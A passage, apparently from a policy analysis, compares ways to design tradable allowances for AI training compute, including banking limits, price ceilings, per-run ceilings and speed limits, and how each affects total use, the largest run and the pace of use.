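| Flow control, three-for-one surrender or a 24% reserve | Works | Fails: 10.7 to 13.9 units | Weak: 2 to 3 times the quota |
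| Bank cut to 21% | Works | Fails: 6.05 units | Works, within 21% |
| Loans of 5%, with expiry | Works if developers repay | Fails: 5.05 units | Works, within 5% |
| Soft price ceiling, with expiry | Exceeds the cap by the reserve | Fails: 5 units plus the reserve | Exceeds the quota by the reserve |
| Hard price ceiling | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Price floor | Works | No effect | Little effect when demand is high |
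| Holding limit of 2 units | Works | Works, if it covers all of a model's training | Fails: 3 times the quota |
| Per-run ceiling, with free banking | Works | Works | Fails: 4 times the quota |
| Speed limit of 2 units a year per developer | Works | Works within a year | Works, within twice the quota |

If the cap on total use is meant to save electricity, a FLOP used later might do less harm, since newer chips use less power per FLOP. But if the regulator wants to limit total effective compute, free banking fails. Under a cap that falls threefold a year, developers that use each quota as it arrives get four times the first year's quota in effective compute over the four years, while those that save everything until the fourth year get 40 times.

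A regulator with a reliable per-run ceiling does not need allowances to expire in order to limit the largest run. If it is not also worried about pace, it could let developers save as many allowances as they like.

A regulator worried about pace could still let each developer save one month's quota. The market could then use 5.4 units in a year, 8 percent more than the cap. With a per-run ceiling of one unit, developers could do six full-size runs in the fourth year if they could bank at most 21 percent of the quota, compared with 20 under free banking.
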